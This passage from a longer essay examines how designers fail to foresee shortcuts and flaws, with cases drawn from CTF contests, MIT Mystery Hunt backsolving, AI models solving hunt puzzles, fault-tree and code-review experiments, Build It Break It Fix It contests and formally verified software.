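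Some of these cases may have been guesses. A challenge called Substitution, whose flags were the names of Disney songs, accounts for 165 of the 530. Students who submitted another variant's song were four times as likely to put spaces between the words, although the decrypted title had none. Burket and colleagues think these students had heard the answer from others. But a student guessing Disney songs would probably type the spaces too, and picoCTF did not penalise wrong guesses.

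Variants also can't stop teams from telling each other how to solve a challenge. The organisers still thought variants were useful enough to keep, and picoCTF was using them in 2018.

### Unintended solutions as fair play

Many players think an unintended solution is as good as any other. Venax writes that nobody will hesitate to use one if it breaks no rules, because teams are racing each other. The contests reward people for making software do things its authors did not want, so it would be odd to complain when players do this to the challenge itself.

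Unintended solutions can also teach something new. *PHP filters chain*, an article by the security company Synacktiv, explains how to build code for PHP to run by repeatedly converting text between character encodings. Synacktiv says a CTF write-up, probably loknop's, was the first to describe the technique in detail. The technique became widely known only around the end of 2021.

This argument works well for "includer's revenge" and badly for ZOR, where a student who had the unencrypted message learned nothing about encryption. picoCTF's organisers arrange challenges so that each teaches a skill needed for later ones, and a student who takes a shortcut may miss the lesson. A solver can still teach others both lessons by publishing both the intended and the unintended solution. *easy-jail*, a write-up of a challenge from a 2025 qualifying contest, explains the intended solution and then how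 players broke the challenge in ways its author had not expected.

An unintended solution counts as a failure of the author's foresight, whether it is brilliant or trivial and whether or not it deserves points.

### How common they are

No contest seems to have published a count of unintended solutions across all its challenges. WeCTF lists the intended solution and number of solves for nearly every challenge, but not how the teams solved them. Organisers could find out by asking each team for the script it used. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues point out that experts build every contest from scratch, which limits more generally what researchers can learn from how people play.

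Published cases don't reliably show how common unintended solutions are. People are more likely to write about a solution that surprised them than about a challenge that everyone solved as planned, which makes unintended solutions look more common than they are. But a team that finds one may keep quiet about it, or may never learn that the author intended a different solution, so some may go uncounted. Nobody has shown which bias is larger.

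## Reports from writers of puzzle hunts

Writers of puzzle hunts know before they start that teams will backsolve, working out a feeder puzzle's answer from the metapuzzle instead of solving the feeder. Designers of hacking challenges, by contrast, often learn of an unintended solution only when a player uses it. The puzzle writers' accounts are therefore a way to judge how much it helps a designer to know what kind of shortcut to expect.

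### How a metapuzzle leaks

A metapuzzle is solved using the feeder answers, so it works only if those answers meet certain conditions. A team that understands the metapuzzle knows what conditions the answers it hasn't found yet must meet.

Plotkin (2011), in *Puzzle structure in 2015*, invents an example in which ten feeder answers are all ten-letter names of scientists or inventors. Solvers put them in order of discovery, then take the first letter of the first answer, the second letter of the second, and so on. A team missing only the fourth answer gets INS-GHTFUL and can fill the gap. It then knows that the missing name has ten letters, that the fourth is I, and roughly when the person worked. With an encyclopedia, that is probably enough to find MARIE CURIE.

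Writers could prevent this by making the metapuzzle unsolvable without all ten names, but they have good reasons not to. Gottlieb (1998), in *Secrets of the MIT Mystery Hunt*, an undergraduate thesis by someone who had written two hunts, advises that a team should be able to finish after solving 75 to 80% of the puzzles, because some puzzles will turn out to have fatal flaws and every team has subjects it is bad at. (A third of the 1996 hunt was about music, and Gottlieb could not help with any of those puzzles.) DeVincentis, in *The Hell, Michigan Round at the 2024 MIT Mystery Hunt*, puts the usual requirement at 60 to 80%. The spare information that lets a team finish despite a broken puzzle also helps it work out the answer to a puzzle it never solved.

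Teams do use this slack. One hunt's *Wrap Up* reports that 211 teams finished the story, but only 105 solved every puzzle. The first team to solve the final metapuzzle took 1 hour 19 minutes, and the first to solve every puzzle took 2 hours 32 minutes.

### From 100,000 words to five

A metapuzzle reveals more about a missing answer when fewer words fit its conditions. Suppose the missing answer is in a list of 100,000 words and phrases, and the metapuzzle reveals its length, one of its letters and its theme. The fractions below are round guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the clues are independent.

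| What the team knows | Share of candidates that fit | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is in the list | | 100,000 |
| It has eight letters | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| It has a particular third letter | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| It fits the theme | 1 in 100 | 5 |

If the organisers allow only one guess, a team with five equally likely candidate answers has a 20% chance of being right, and a team with 500 has a 0.2% chance.

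The 2026 Mystery Hunt instead made teams wait after wrong guesses, and the wait grew. A growing wait stops nearly all blind guessing but barely slows a team that has worked out the theme. Suppose the wait starts at one minute and doubles each time. A team that has used the theme to narrow the answer to five candidates waits at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 minutes. After *n* wrong guesses the total wait is 2^*n* − 1 minutes, so a team with 500 candidates can fit only 12 guesses into a 50-hour hunt, which gives it a 2.4% chance of finding the answer. If the wait stayed at one minute, the same team could try all 500 in under eight and a half hours.

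Solvers can't always tell beforehand whether a shortcut will work. In the 2025 hunt, Irpan (2025) expected an easy backsolve from a metapuzzle called The Jewelry Store, but so many answers fitted that the team gave up on it and solved the last feeder directly. In 2026, Irpan had four of the seven component answers for another puzzle and ran a script that produced hundreds of possible letter patterns. One of them, OMI???D, suggested a word that suited the puzzle's theme. Irpan was unsure about submitting it, but a teammate did, and it was right.

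### Other ways to skip work

That guess was not a backsolve, because the information came from the puzzle's own components. Solvers can skip steps inside a puzzle without a metapuzzle. In 2025, Irpan's team used Nutrimatic, a search tool that lists common phrases fitting a partial pattern, to find a 17-letter answer from six of its letters. In 2026, a tired member of the team who wanted to stop working on a puzzle called Keep Going entered STOP, which solved it.

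A team can also solve the metapuzzle early and never return to the unsolved feeders. Irpan (2024) estimates that strong solvers who solve the metapuzzle with 70% of the feeders often skip half the work. In 2025, Irpan's team solved a metapuzzle without any feeder answers by breaking its cipher with brute force.

A writer who blocks one of these shortcuts may leave the others open. For example, choosing feeder answers with no common theme makes backsolving harder, but it doesn't stop someone who has six letters out of 17 from guessing the rest.

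### From cheating to solving

The writers of the 1996 Mystery Hunt relied on teams being able to solve a metapuzzle with one input missing. As Gottlieb describes it, the hunt had 36 puzzles in three groups of 12, and each group had a final metapuzzle that needed 13 inputs. A team could get the thirteenth input for each metapuzzle only by solving one of the other two, in a circle, so it had to solve its first metapuzzle with 12 inputs. If none of the three had been solvable that way, the hunt would have stopped. One of them did fail, but because it depended on subjective judgments about music. Nobody had test-solved it, and the organisers eventually had to give out the answer.

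Backsolving a feeder was less respectable. In Plotkin's first few hunts, the team preferred not to submit backsolved answers because doing so seemed like a form of cheating. It also gained them nothing once they had solved the metapuzzle, since the first team to solve the last puzzle wins.

The organisers of the 2011 hunt changed this by awarding points for every solved puzzle, which helped teams unlock new ones, and by adding a checkbox to the answer page where teams could say whether they had backsolved. The points gave teams a reason to go back for missing answers, and the checkbox made backsolving feel legitimate. Teams backsolved far more that year, and Plotkin thought everybody had more fun. Plotkin concluded that "backsolving is solving" and compared it to using the crossing letters in a crossword.

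Some solvers still choose to avoid backsolving. In 2024, Irpan's team normally didn't let its members look at a metapuzzle until they had solved all its feeders. But by 2026, Irpan was reporting repeated backsolves as a routine part of the weekend.

Organisers who accept backsolving can still lose something they wanted. In 2025, Irpan's team was missing from the montage of team photos at the closing event because it had backsolved the puzzle through which teams were supposed to submit their photos. The answer checker tested only for the right word, so the team could solve the puzzle without learning that the organisers also wanted a photo.

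### Closing a shortcut that testers missed

Even writers who expect shortcuts can misjudge a particular metapuzzle. For the 2024 hunt, DeVincentis wrote a round of seven puzzles in which every pair of puzzles shared an answer, making 21 answers in all. The metapuzzle placed these answers on a ring-shaped surface so that three met at each of 14 points. At each point, solvers had to find the one letter that the three answers shared. The 14 letters, read around the ring, spelled DISHARMONIZING.

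Test-solvers managed this with 16 of the 21 answers, which seemed barely enough. Then an editor pointed out that none of them had tried brute force. DeVincentis wrote a program to try it on the metapuzzle and found that the 11 answers from two of the seven puzzles were enough to solve it. Judging by other combinations, a team might need even fewer.

Because of the geometry, two complete puzzles fix two of the 14 letters, narrow eight more to a few options each and leave four blank. Few people could work out the word from that, but a program can check every 14-letter word, and very few fit the pattern. The testers had shown how many answers people needed if they followed the intended route, which was little help in predicting how many an attacker would need.

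The writers scrapped the metapuzzle's answer and all 21 feeder answers, and chose a new final answer that Nutrimatic couldn't find. New testers solved the replacement just as easily as the original, so this defence didn't make the puzzle harder for honest solvers. The writers had to do a lot of extra work, though they were lucky to discover the problem before anyone had written most of the feeders.

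Another defence against backsolving is to use feeder answers that have no common theme. The answers in the scrapped version included SNAIL, MARINARA and DOCTOR DOOM, and apart from some chemistry terms they had no common subject. DeVincentis chose them for their letters rather than to prevent backsolving, but a team missing one still could not have used a theme to guess it. In the example above, the lack of a theme would leave 500 candidates instead of five.

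Gottlieb says the answers in a hunt usually do belong together because consistency is elegant and because inputs to the same puzzle tend to resemble each other anyway. But solvers don't need a theme to spot a mistake. If the answers are ordinary English words, anyone who gets BAJKET can see that it's wrong.

### Weakening the link between answers and metapuzzles

Cardinality, the team that wrote the 2026 hunt, made some milestones independent of the puzzle answers. In the opening round, each solved puzzle released information about imaginary monsters. Teams used this information, rather than the answers, to solve larger puzzles called capstones, so a capstone revealed nothing about the answer to an unsolved puzzle. At the end, all the answers went into one pool, and teams had to work out which metapuzzle each belonged to.

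Irpan saw a different advantage in this, as it let the writers arrange the feeders by difficulty without worrying about which metapuzzle needed which answer. But the capstones felt less important than ordinary metapuzzles, so Irpan's team neglected them and realised too late how much of the hunt opened only after teams solved them.

Guess limits affect honest solvers too. In the finale of the 2026 hunt, Irpan's team had lengthened its wait between guesses, partly by submitting jokes. The organisers offered to check the next answer informally, but some excited solvers submitted a promising phrase before anyone could stop them, and the team had to wait five minutes. It was one in the morning, and the organisers reset the limit so that everyone could go to bed.

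Where limits on guesses are fairly relaxed, puzzles.wiki recommends backsolving, because unlocking new puzzles is usually worth the risk of a temporary lockout. Organisers may also need a rule against automated guessing. Puzzle University's *University Policies* allow teams to inspect the website's source code but forbid them to write code that tries a dictionary of answers in the submission box.

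Sometimes a writer notices a shortcut and leaves it in. In a puzzle for the 2025 Teammate Hunt, solvers assembled oddly shaped quadrilaterals and calculated their areas, each of which gave a letter. In *Teammate Hunt 2025 Author Notes*, vEnhance (2025) explains that solvers could find the answer with Nutrimatic quite early and that there was no elegant way to prevent this. Since some of the areas were annoying to calculate, vEnhance didn't think people who measured one or two shapes and guessed the rest were missing much.

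### Hunts that expect solvers to work backwards

The 2025 Mystery Hunt made backsolving part of a round called Paper Trail. The round had eight metapuzzles called the Shell Corporations. Some of these shells used the answers to other shells as inputs, and one used its own answer. Irpan's team was stuck until somebody asked whether shell corporations should contain other shell corporations. People then shouted across the room what their shells needed, and the team backsolved at least three of the eight.

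The round's final puzzle depended on how the shells were connected. A team could backsolve a shell's answer without learning all its connections, so Irpan's team had to go back and finish solving one of the shells in the intended direction. Requiring the connections is a better goal check than an answer box, because solvers learn them by understanding the puzzle. The writers could therefore allow backsolving without letting teams skip that understanding.

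In the 2026 hunt, a casino-themed round encouraged solvers to work with incomplete information. Teams spent chips to draw clues one at a time and could draw the same clue more than once. *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2026* (2026), an account by one of the writers, describes calculations for a version with 62 clues drawn at random. By the standard formula for such draws, a team would need about 86 draws on average to see 47 of the clues and about 206 more to see the other 15, so a team that solved the puzzle without those 15 would avoid most of the draws.

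The writers later fixed the order of the draws in advance, but Irpan still found the last clues increasingly hard to get and so had a reason to solve early. The first design had released clues as teams earned chips in a game, but in a test that April, solvers preferred to wait for more clues instead of solving early. The writers replaced the game with small tasks that teams could complete using the clues they already had.

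Most puzzles in that hunt went through two test-solves without hints, and testers completed each full round at least once. These tests are good at revealing honest misunderstandings. In *Some puzzle-writing thoughts from an amateur*, vEnhance (2021) compares testing to debugging and recalls puzzles that failed because testers did something very different from what the author wanted. But the DISHARMONIZING episode shows that testers who are trying to enjoy a puzzle may not attack it.

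### Hunts that proved too hard

Writers also make the opposite mistake and overrate the solvers. Most hunts end by Sunday morning, but the winners of the 2013 Mystery Hunt finished at 3:18 p.m. on Monday, about three days after the start. According to Boston Magazine's *The Thrill of MIT's Mystery Hunt*, the winning team hadn't completed the first round by Saturday and was worried about its progress, but then discovered it was in first place.

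The writers wanted a hunt without backsolving. Partway through, they began handing out hints and free answers. One of Plotkin's teammates, Chris Cieslik, argued that the free answers replaced answers that teams would otherwise have backsolved. On this view, backsolving lets teams get past weak puzzles, and the writers had removed that option. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the free answers, because the puzzles were also too hard.

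At least one tester had noticed a warning sign. In *A Prelude to the Inevitable Long Post About MIT Mystery Hunt 2023*, Irpan (2023) describes spending nine hours over a week testing a 2013 puzzle called Infinite Cryptogram. Irpan, who was not yet 18, reported that it seemed long but explained this away by assuming that "real hunters" would be much faster.

Ten years later, Irpan helped to write another hunt that ran into Monday and needed a similarly large number of free answers. The team originally planned a fairly easy section, a medium section and some very hard rounds. The easy section turned out to be medium, the medium section turned out to be medium to hard, and the hardest rounds became even harder. Irpan blames "a systematic underestimation of difficulty and length".

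Chen, another of that hunt's writers, thinks in *Mystery Hunt 2023* that most of the individual puzzles were defensible but that the puzzles were too hard on average. Test-solving had looked much the same as it had for the 2021 hunt. Nobody had tested the whole hunt, because that would have taken far more hours than the testers had. Chen thinks the writers should have watched the difficulty of entire rounds more closely.

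Puzzles that look acceptable one by one can still make a hunt too long. Suppose a hunt has 150 puzzles, and the writers misjudge the time for each by about an hour, in either direction and independently. Many of these errors cancel out, so the estimate for the whole hunt is typically off by about 12 hours of work. If every puzzle instead takes 20 minutes longer than planned, which an editor would hardly notice on a single puzzle, the hunt needs 50 extra hours of work.

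Gottlieb blames such errors on the writer already knowing the technique for solving the puzzle, which makes the crucial idea seem obvious. The 2024 hunt's *Post to be Named Later* gives an example. Its writer thought a puzzle about radio advertisements was easy and resented having to add clues, but the first testers then needed several days and a hint at every step.

No team could finish the 1995 hunt without the answer to one particular puzzle, so Gottlieb needed it to be easy and adapted it from a magazine. Professional editors had already checked the original, and every team solved the adapted puzzle soon after the start. Adapting a published puzzle is safer than trusting the writer's own judgment, although solvers generally want new puzzles.

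A puzzle can be too hard to solve the intended way but too easy to solve another way. In 2026, Irpan's team got stuck after the first step of a puzzle called Imaginary Factorizations and eventually backsolved it. Organisers are more likely to notice that a puzzle is too hard, because stuck teams ask for hints. A successful backsolve looks to them like any other solve unless they ask the team how it got the answer.

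At least one recent hunt went well. In 2026, the winning team solved about 230 puzzles in about 50 hours, according to The Tech's *The Providence Bureau of Invest-Egg-Ations wins the 2026 MIT Mystery Hunt* (2026). Fifteen of roughly 280 teams had solved everything by noon on Monday.

### AI models on hunt puzzles

Irpan's team used AI models a little during that hunt, mostly after web searches had failed. When Irpan couldn't work out what a chart showed, Google's Gemini 3 identified its subject, which helped the team make progress on two other tasks. Irpan thought the models had little overall effect on the team's solving time.

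After the hunt, people gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro a few of the text-only puzzles, and it solved two of them on the first attempt. It solved Imaginary Factorizations, which Irpan's team had been unable to solve directly, in 41 minutes, and another puzzle, for which it had five letters, in 16 minutes. Both puzzles were close to mathematics or programming, which suits AI models.

Newer models do well on a wider range of puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) reported results for nine models on the same 255 human-written puzzles. GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. Together, the nine solved all but 17 puzzles, or more than 90%. The models tended to fail on the same puzzles, and most of the extra solves came from an older model rather than the second-best current one. A team adding a second model might therefore gain more from a weaker one that makes different mistakes.

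These are single puzzles, and no published benchmark seems to cover a complete hunt, where solvers must also work out what each puzzle requires and how the answers fit together. Backsolving requires the use of partial information, on which there is some evidence. *CrossWordBench* (2025) tested more than 20 models on crosswords and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can benefit from more crossing letters.

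An AI model could make backsolving easier even if it can't solve the feeder. In the example with 100,000 words, an ordinary script can apply the length and the known letter, but somebody has to decide which of the remaining 500 words suit the theme. A language model can do that in moments. The growing wait would still stop it from trying all 500, but it would only need to try the words that suit the theme.

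Some organisers have banned this kind of help. Key Clues Challenge's *Rules* forbid teams to ask a language model to solve a puzzle or a significant part of one, and compare this to looking at the website's source code. Teams may still use a model to research an unfamiliar topic or interpret a single crossword clue. The organisers can't tell from a submitted answer whether a team followed the rule, and people could disagree about what counts as "a significant part". Irpan would also prefer a ban, but says it hasn't mattered much so far because the models haven't been helpful enough.

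## Controlled tests of how many flaws designers and reviewers miss

Players, contest organisers and puzzle writers seldom count the designs that worked as intended, so their reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Fifty published unintended solutions would be far more alarming if they came from 100 challenges than if they came from 10,000.

The reports also don't show how many flaws a single design contains. An experimenter can get both totals by setting many people the same task and counting every result, or by using a product whose flaws they already know.

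### Noticing that a list is incomplete

Engineers often plan for failure with a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. A designer who lists the ways round an obstacle does much the same. The list will probably have gaps, so it matters whether the designer can tell roughly how much is missing.

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on why cars fail to start. They showed 93 people a fault tree with six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh category covered all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failed starts each category caused. Two more groups of students saw the same tree with three of its branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone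 that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

People who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The psychologists later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" in the full diagram | What "other" should have become | What it became |
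|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only 16% of the missing share into "other", and the second group moved 28%. Both groups gave the rest to the causes they could see.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, moving 41% of the missing share, against 16% for students who saw the same diagram. Only 29 mechanics took part, including the 13 who saw the full version. But a later experiment, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, had a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust completely for what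 was missing.

Some of this may have another explanation, which is that people dividing 100 failures among several categories start from equal shares and adjust from there. An equal share rises from 14% with seven categories to 25% with four, so removing branches would push up every remaining category whether or not people had forgotten about the ignition. But this can't easily explain why, in a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. A designer with a short list of possible attacks could make the same mistake and conclude that an attack is unlikely.

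The experiment differs from design work because somebody else had drawn the diagram. Designers who draw up their own lists leave out whatever didn't occur to them. Those omissions are probably harder to notice than a battery missing from somebody else's diagram, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Experts' confidence and shared causes

Slovic and colleagues also describe a test of seven internationally known engineers, who had to predict how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual property of the clay could have misled all of them.

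Layers of protection are also weaker when a single cause can damage several of them. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Its designers hadn't separated the electrical cables that controlled them, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

Suppose each of five safety systems fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it. If they fail independently, all five fail together 1 time in 10 billion. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables all five, the true figure is at least 1 in 1,000, and the designer has underestimated the risk by a factor of at least ten million. The calculation for each system could be correct, but the designer left out a branch of the fault tree in which all five fail at once.

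### Reviewers and known flaws

Software companies ask programmers to read each other's code partly to catch such omissions. To see how well this works, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. The flaws were of three common types: cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery. In SQL injection, the database treats text that a visitor types into a form as a command. In cross-site request forgery, one website tricks a visitor's browser into sending a request to another.

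None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between developers may come from how readily they reported a flaw.

The reviewers could have been reasonably good even though none of the 30 found all seven flaws. If every reviewer had a 50% chance of spotting each flaw, independently, a given reviewer would find all seven only 1 time in 128, and there would be a 79% chance that none of the 30 did. Even if the chance of spotting each flaw were 70%, there would still be about an 8% chance that no reviewer found all seven.

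Several reviewers together should do much better than one if they miss different things, but adding reviewers catches easy flaws much sooner than hard ones. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting each of seven flaws, five independent reviewers would have an 80% chance of finding all seven. If one of the seven is hard and each reviewer has only a 5% chance of spotting it, the group's chance of finding all seven drops to about 19%.

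Comparing two reviewers' lists can also give an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. If one reviewer finds six flaws and another finds four, with two in common, then the second reviewer found a third of the first one's flaws. If that reviewer finds a third of everything, the program has 12 flaws. Together the two have found eight, so four remain. In general, with *a* flaws on one list, *b* on the other and *c* on both, the estimated total is

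*a* × *b* / *c*

The estimate is usually too low. Easy flaws turn up on both lists, and this overlap makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. Flaws that neither reviewer could recognise don't affect the calculation.

Reviewers sometimes miss a flaw only because they aren't looking for one. In another experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who had missed the flaw found it after the researchers told them it was there, but 60 others still couldn't.

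### Building programs and breaking them

Researchers at the University of Maryland study designers and searchers together in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reports on three contests in 2015 with 116 teams. Teams first had about two weeks to write a program to the organisers' specification. Breaking teams, most of which had also built a program, then spent about two weeks attacking everyone's work, with access to the source code. For each flaw, they had to submit a test case, which a computer checked. The builders could then repair their programs.

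In the first contest, teams wrote software to log who entered and left each room of an art gallery. Someone who had the log file but not the password should not be able to read it or change it unnoticed. In the other two contests, teams wrote the software for a cash machine and its bank. The attacker controlled the network between them and could read, alter, delay or repeat any message.

The organisers foresaw some of the mistakes. They expected some teams to encrypt each log entry separately, which makes adding entries faster but lets an attacker copy or reorder entries without being able to read them. One successful team protected the whole file with a code that stops matching if any part of the file is changed. This is a goal check, because it works however the attacker changed the file.

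The cash machine had a similar trap. In one real attack, the attacker watched the machine send the bank an encrypted order to withdraw money, then sent the same message again. The bank took the money from the account twice, and the attacker never had to decrypt anything. Encryption stops an attacker from reading a message, but the team had treated it as if it also guaranteed that the message was new.

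Unlike the reports from hacking contests, these results include the programs that attackers failed to break. Of the 101 programs that passed the basic tests, 61 were gallery logs and 40 were cash machines. Attackers found a security flaw in nearly every cash machine. They found flaws in a much smaller share of the logs, even though the same researchers ran both contests and most competitors came from the same online course. Ruef and colleagues suggest that the attacker on the network had more options. The failure rate on one task would therefore have poorly predicted the rate on the other.

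### Choices that affected security

Teams could use any programming language. Attackers found security flaws in 12 of the 16 programs written in C or C++, which are fast but let a programmer read or overwrite the wrong part of memory by mistake. After allowing for other differences between teams, Ruef and colleagues estimated that the odds of a known security flaw were 8.5 times as high in C or C++ as in languages like Java, which automatically check for more of these mistakes. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of the contests, put the odds at 11 times as high.

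When Ruef and colleagues stopped counting crashes caused by memory errors as security flaws, the effect of programming language was no longer statistically significant. This is what one would expect from Anderson's advice about removing a whole family of bugs. Teams chose their own languages, though, so the comparison can't rule out differences in the kind of programmer who picks C.

The scoring gave teams a reason to pick C or C++. Before the attacks, programs in those languages earned about 92 points more than programs in the safer languages, mainly for speed. A team lost 100 points for an exploited security flaw. It could therefore expect to gain about as much from a fast language as it would lose from one successful attack, and the gain was certain. Some flaws that look like a lack of foresight may come from designers who saw the risk and accepted it.

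The safest programs left the difficult work to well-tested cryptographic libraries, especially ones with few settings to get wrong, so an attacker would have had to break the library itself. One team sent all its messages through the standard encryption that websites use. Another used a library that offers little more than a way to encrypt a message and a way to decrypt it.

Breaking teams that had also built a working program found about five more security flaws than those that hadn't, and each extra team member added about one. Having just solved the same problem probably helped people guess where others had gone wrong, though teams that build well may just be better programmers. Building a working program, team size and the choice of task together explain only about 3% of the variation between teams. The 26 teams that used automated tools to search for bugs did no better than the rest.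 Such tools mostly look for crashes and similar faults, so they can miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a bank program accepting the same withdrawal twice.

### How the organisers lost count

The contest's designers also failed to foresee a problem. They needed to know how many separate flaws each program had, but breaking teams often reported the same flaw in different ways. So they gave builders a reason to identify duplicates by deducting points for only one bug when a single repair fixed several.

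Many teams left reported bugs unfixed. In the gallery contest, the computer accepted 9,482 reports of bugs of all kinds. Builders made 375 repairs, which resolved 2,252 of those reports, about six per repair. Nobody fixed the bugs in the other 7,230 reports, so the number of separate flaws they describe is unknown. Ruef and colleagues think that teams far from the lead had nothing to gain from making repairs, and that students on the course stopped once they had enough points to pass. The organisers had assumed that everyone would want the highest score.

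They were more careful about other shortcuts. They divided the points for a flaw among everyone who found it, to discourage breaking teams from swapping discoveries. They also limited how many bugs a team could report against each program. In the cash machine contests, they reduced the limit for ordinary bugs from ten to five so that teams would spend more time on security.

### Slips and misunderstandings

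In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months going through 94 programs by hand. The programs came from four of the contests, including one in which teams built a database with rules about who could see what. The researchers matched 866 successful attacks to the flaws behind them and searched for flaws that the attackers had missed. They found 182 separate security flaws, about two per program.

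They separated slips, where a programmer chooses a sound protection but gets a detail of the code wrong, from misunderstandings, where the programmer has the wrong idea of what protection the program needs or how that protection works.

| Kind of mistake | Programs with at least one |
|---|---|
| A slip | 21% |
| Any misunderstanding | 78% |
| Leaving out a less obvious protection altogether | 45% |
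| Choosing the wrong protection | 21% |
| Choosing the right protection but misusing it | 44% |

These are shares of programs, and one program can appear in several rows. Votipka and colleagues report that attackers exploited all but one of the slips, or 97%, so there were about 29 to 40 slips, or 16% to 22% of the 182 flaws. At most 22% of the programs were free of flaws, since 78% had a misunderstanding.

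A typical misunderstanding was to encrypt data but do nothing to stop people altering it. Secrecy is an obvious part of security, but the need to detect changes is less intuitive, and several teams never considered it. This resembles the fault-tree experiment, except that here the designers left out the branch themselves.

A lack of training probably doesn't explain these flaws. *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020) reports that many of the competitors were experienced programmers who had just finished 24 weeks of security courses, including cryptography and secure coding. They also knew that other teams would attack their programs.

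Misunderstandings were also harder to exploit. Attackers exploited 71% of them, and Votipka and colleagues judged 35% difficult to exploit, compared with none of the slips. The researchers' own search added 42 flaws. If these are among the 182, as the percentages suggest, the attackers missed about 23% of the known flaws, even though they had the source code, a financial incentive and a list of targets. The researchers may have missed some too, so the real share could be higher.

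Testing could therefore give a designer a false sense of progress. Testers remove the slips first because slips are easy to find, so the remaining flaws come disproportionately from ideas that the designer, and perhaps the testers, misunderstood. Votipka and colleagues found that teams that wrote each security check once and reused it made significantly fewer slips than teams that repeated the code in several places.

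### Contest teams and hired reviewers as stand-ins

Votipka and colleagues give several reasons to think that contest teams behave like ordinary developers. Competitors averaged 8.9 years' experience. They had to balance security against speed and features, as companies do, and could choose their own tools and methods. Students on the course had to do well enough to earn their certificate, and other competitors could win prizes of up to $4,000.

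But the typical team had two people and about two weeks to write a program of a few hundred to a few thousand lines. Large companies have security specialists who advise on a design before anyone writes the code, so they would probably catch flaws that such a team would miss. Their developers also spend much of their time changing old software, which the contests didn't involve.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Small programs have fewer interactions between their parts, and the competitors were thinking about security throughout. Breaking teams had two weeks and many programs to attack, whereas a determined attacker can spend years on one. A real product could withstand two weeks of attacks and still have many flaws.

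The contests are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes designers make than of how often they make them. Skilled people who expect an attack can still misunderstand what they have to protect against, and there is no obvious reason why this would stop happening in a larger project. The rate of mistakes may be different there, since it changed so much between the gallery log and the cash machine.

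Hired reviewers are less like real designers, because they don't know the program's history and won't face the consequences of missing a flaw. A designer knows the program far better but may hold the mistaken idea that caused the flaw. An outsider might be better at finding flaws caused by misunderstandings and worse at finding those caused by intricate interactions between distant parts of the code. No published experiment appears to have compared the two groups on the same program.

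### What a proof covers

Some designers go beyond review and testing and prove mathematically that their software does what it should. A test tries particular inputs, and a proof covers every input at once. A proof about software has roughly this form:

If the assumptions *A* are true, then the program *P* always meets the specification *S*.

Wherever such a proof applies, even a searcher with unlimited patience can't find a violation.

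The evidence that it works comes from tests of compilers, which translate the code people write into machine instructions. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without anybody noticing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues describe a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the translated versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had mistranslated the program.

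Yang and colleagues found errors in every ordinary compiler they tested. They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose makers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning, and found no errors in the proved part. This is a fairer comparison than most because the same tool tested all the compilers in the same way. CompCert is simpler than the big commercial compilers, which may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the tool did find errors in CompCert's unproved parts.

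Verified systems can still fail in ways their proofs don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In such systems, several computers work together and have to keep their data consistent even if one breaks down or a message gets lost. All three systems had bugs caused by false assumptions, mostly about how the verified code would interact with unverified code.

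A proof might assume, for example, that a file is safely stored once the operating system reports that it is. If the machine can lose power before the data reaches the disk, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds, even though every line of the proof is still correct. The specification can also require the wrong thing, as the left-luggage clerk's rule about tickets did. And the software that checks the proof could contain a bug.

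The contest results suggest that the specification should be treated with particular suspicion. A proof is very good at removing slips, because it compares the code with the designer's stated intention. But if the designer never realised that an attacker could repeat an old message, the specification probably won't forbid it, and a team could prove that its bank correctly carries out every genuine order even though it would carry out a repeated order twice.

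A proof still makes the designer's job much smaller, because they have to examine a specification and a list of assumptions instead of thinking of every possible attack. Fonseca and colleagues' results show where testers should concentrate. But some assumptions are missing from the list, and people are bad at noticing omissions.

### Flaws that AI finds years later

Contest programs are only a few weeks old, so longer review might remove their flaws, but time alone evidently doesn't remove every flaw, even when many people can read the code. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems found flaws in established software that human reviewers had missed for years. AI has also begun to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that designers rely on.

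A list of these discoveries, like a glitch catalogue, doesn't show what share of the flaws reviewers had missed. Running the same AI system on programs with known flaws would measure the share it finds.

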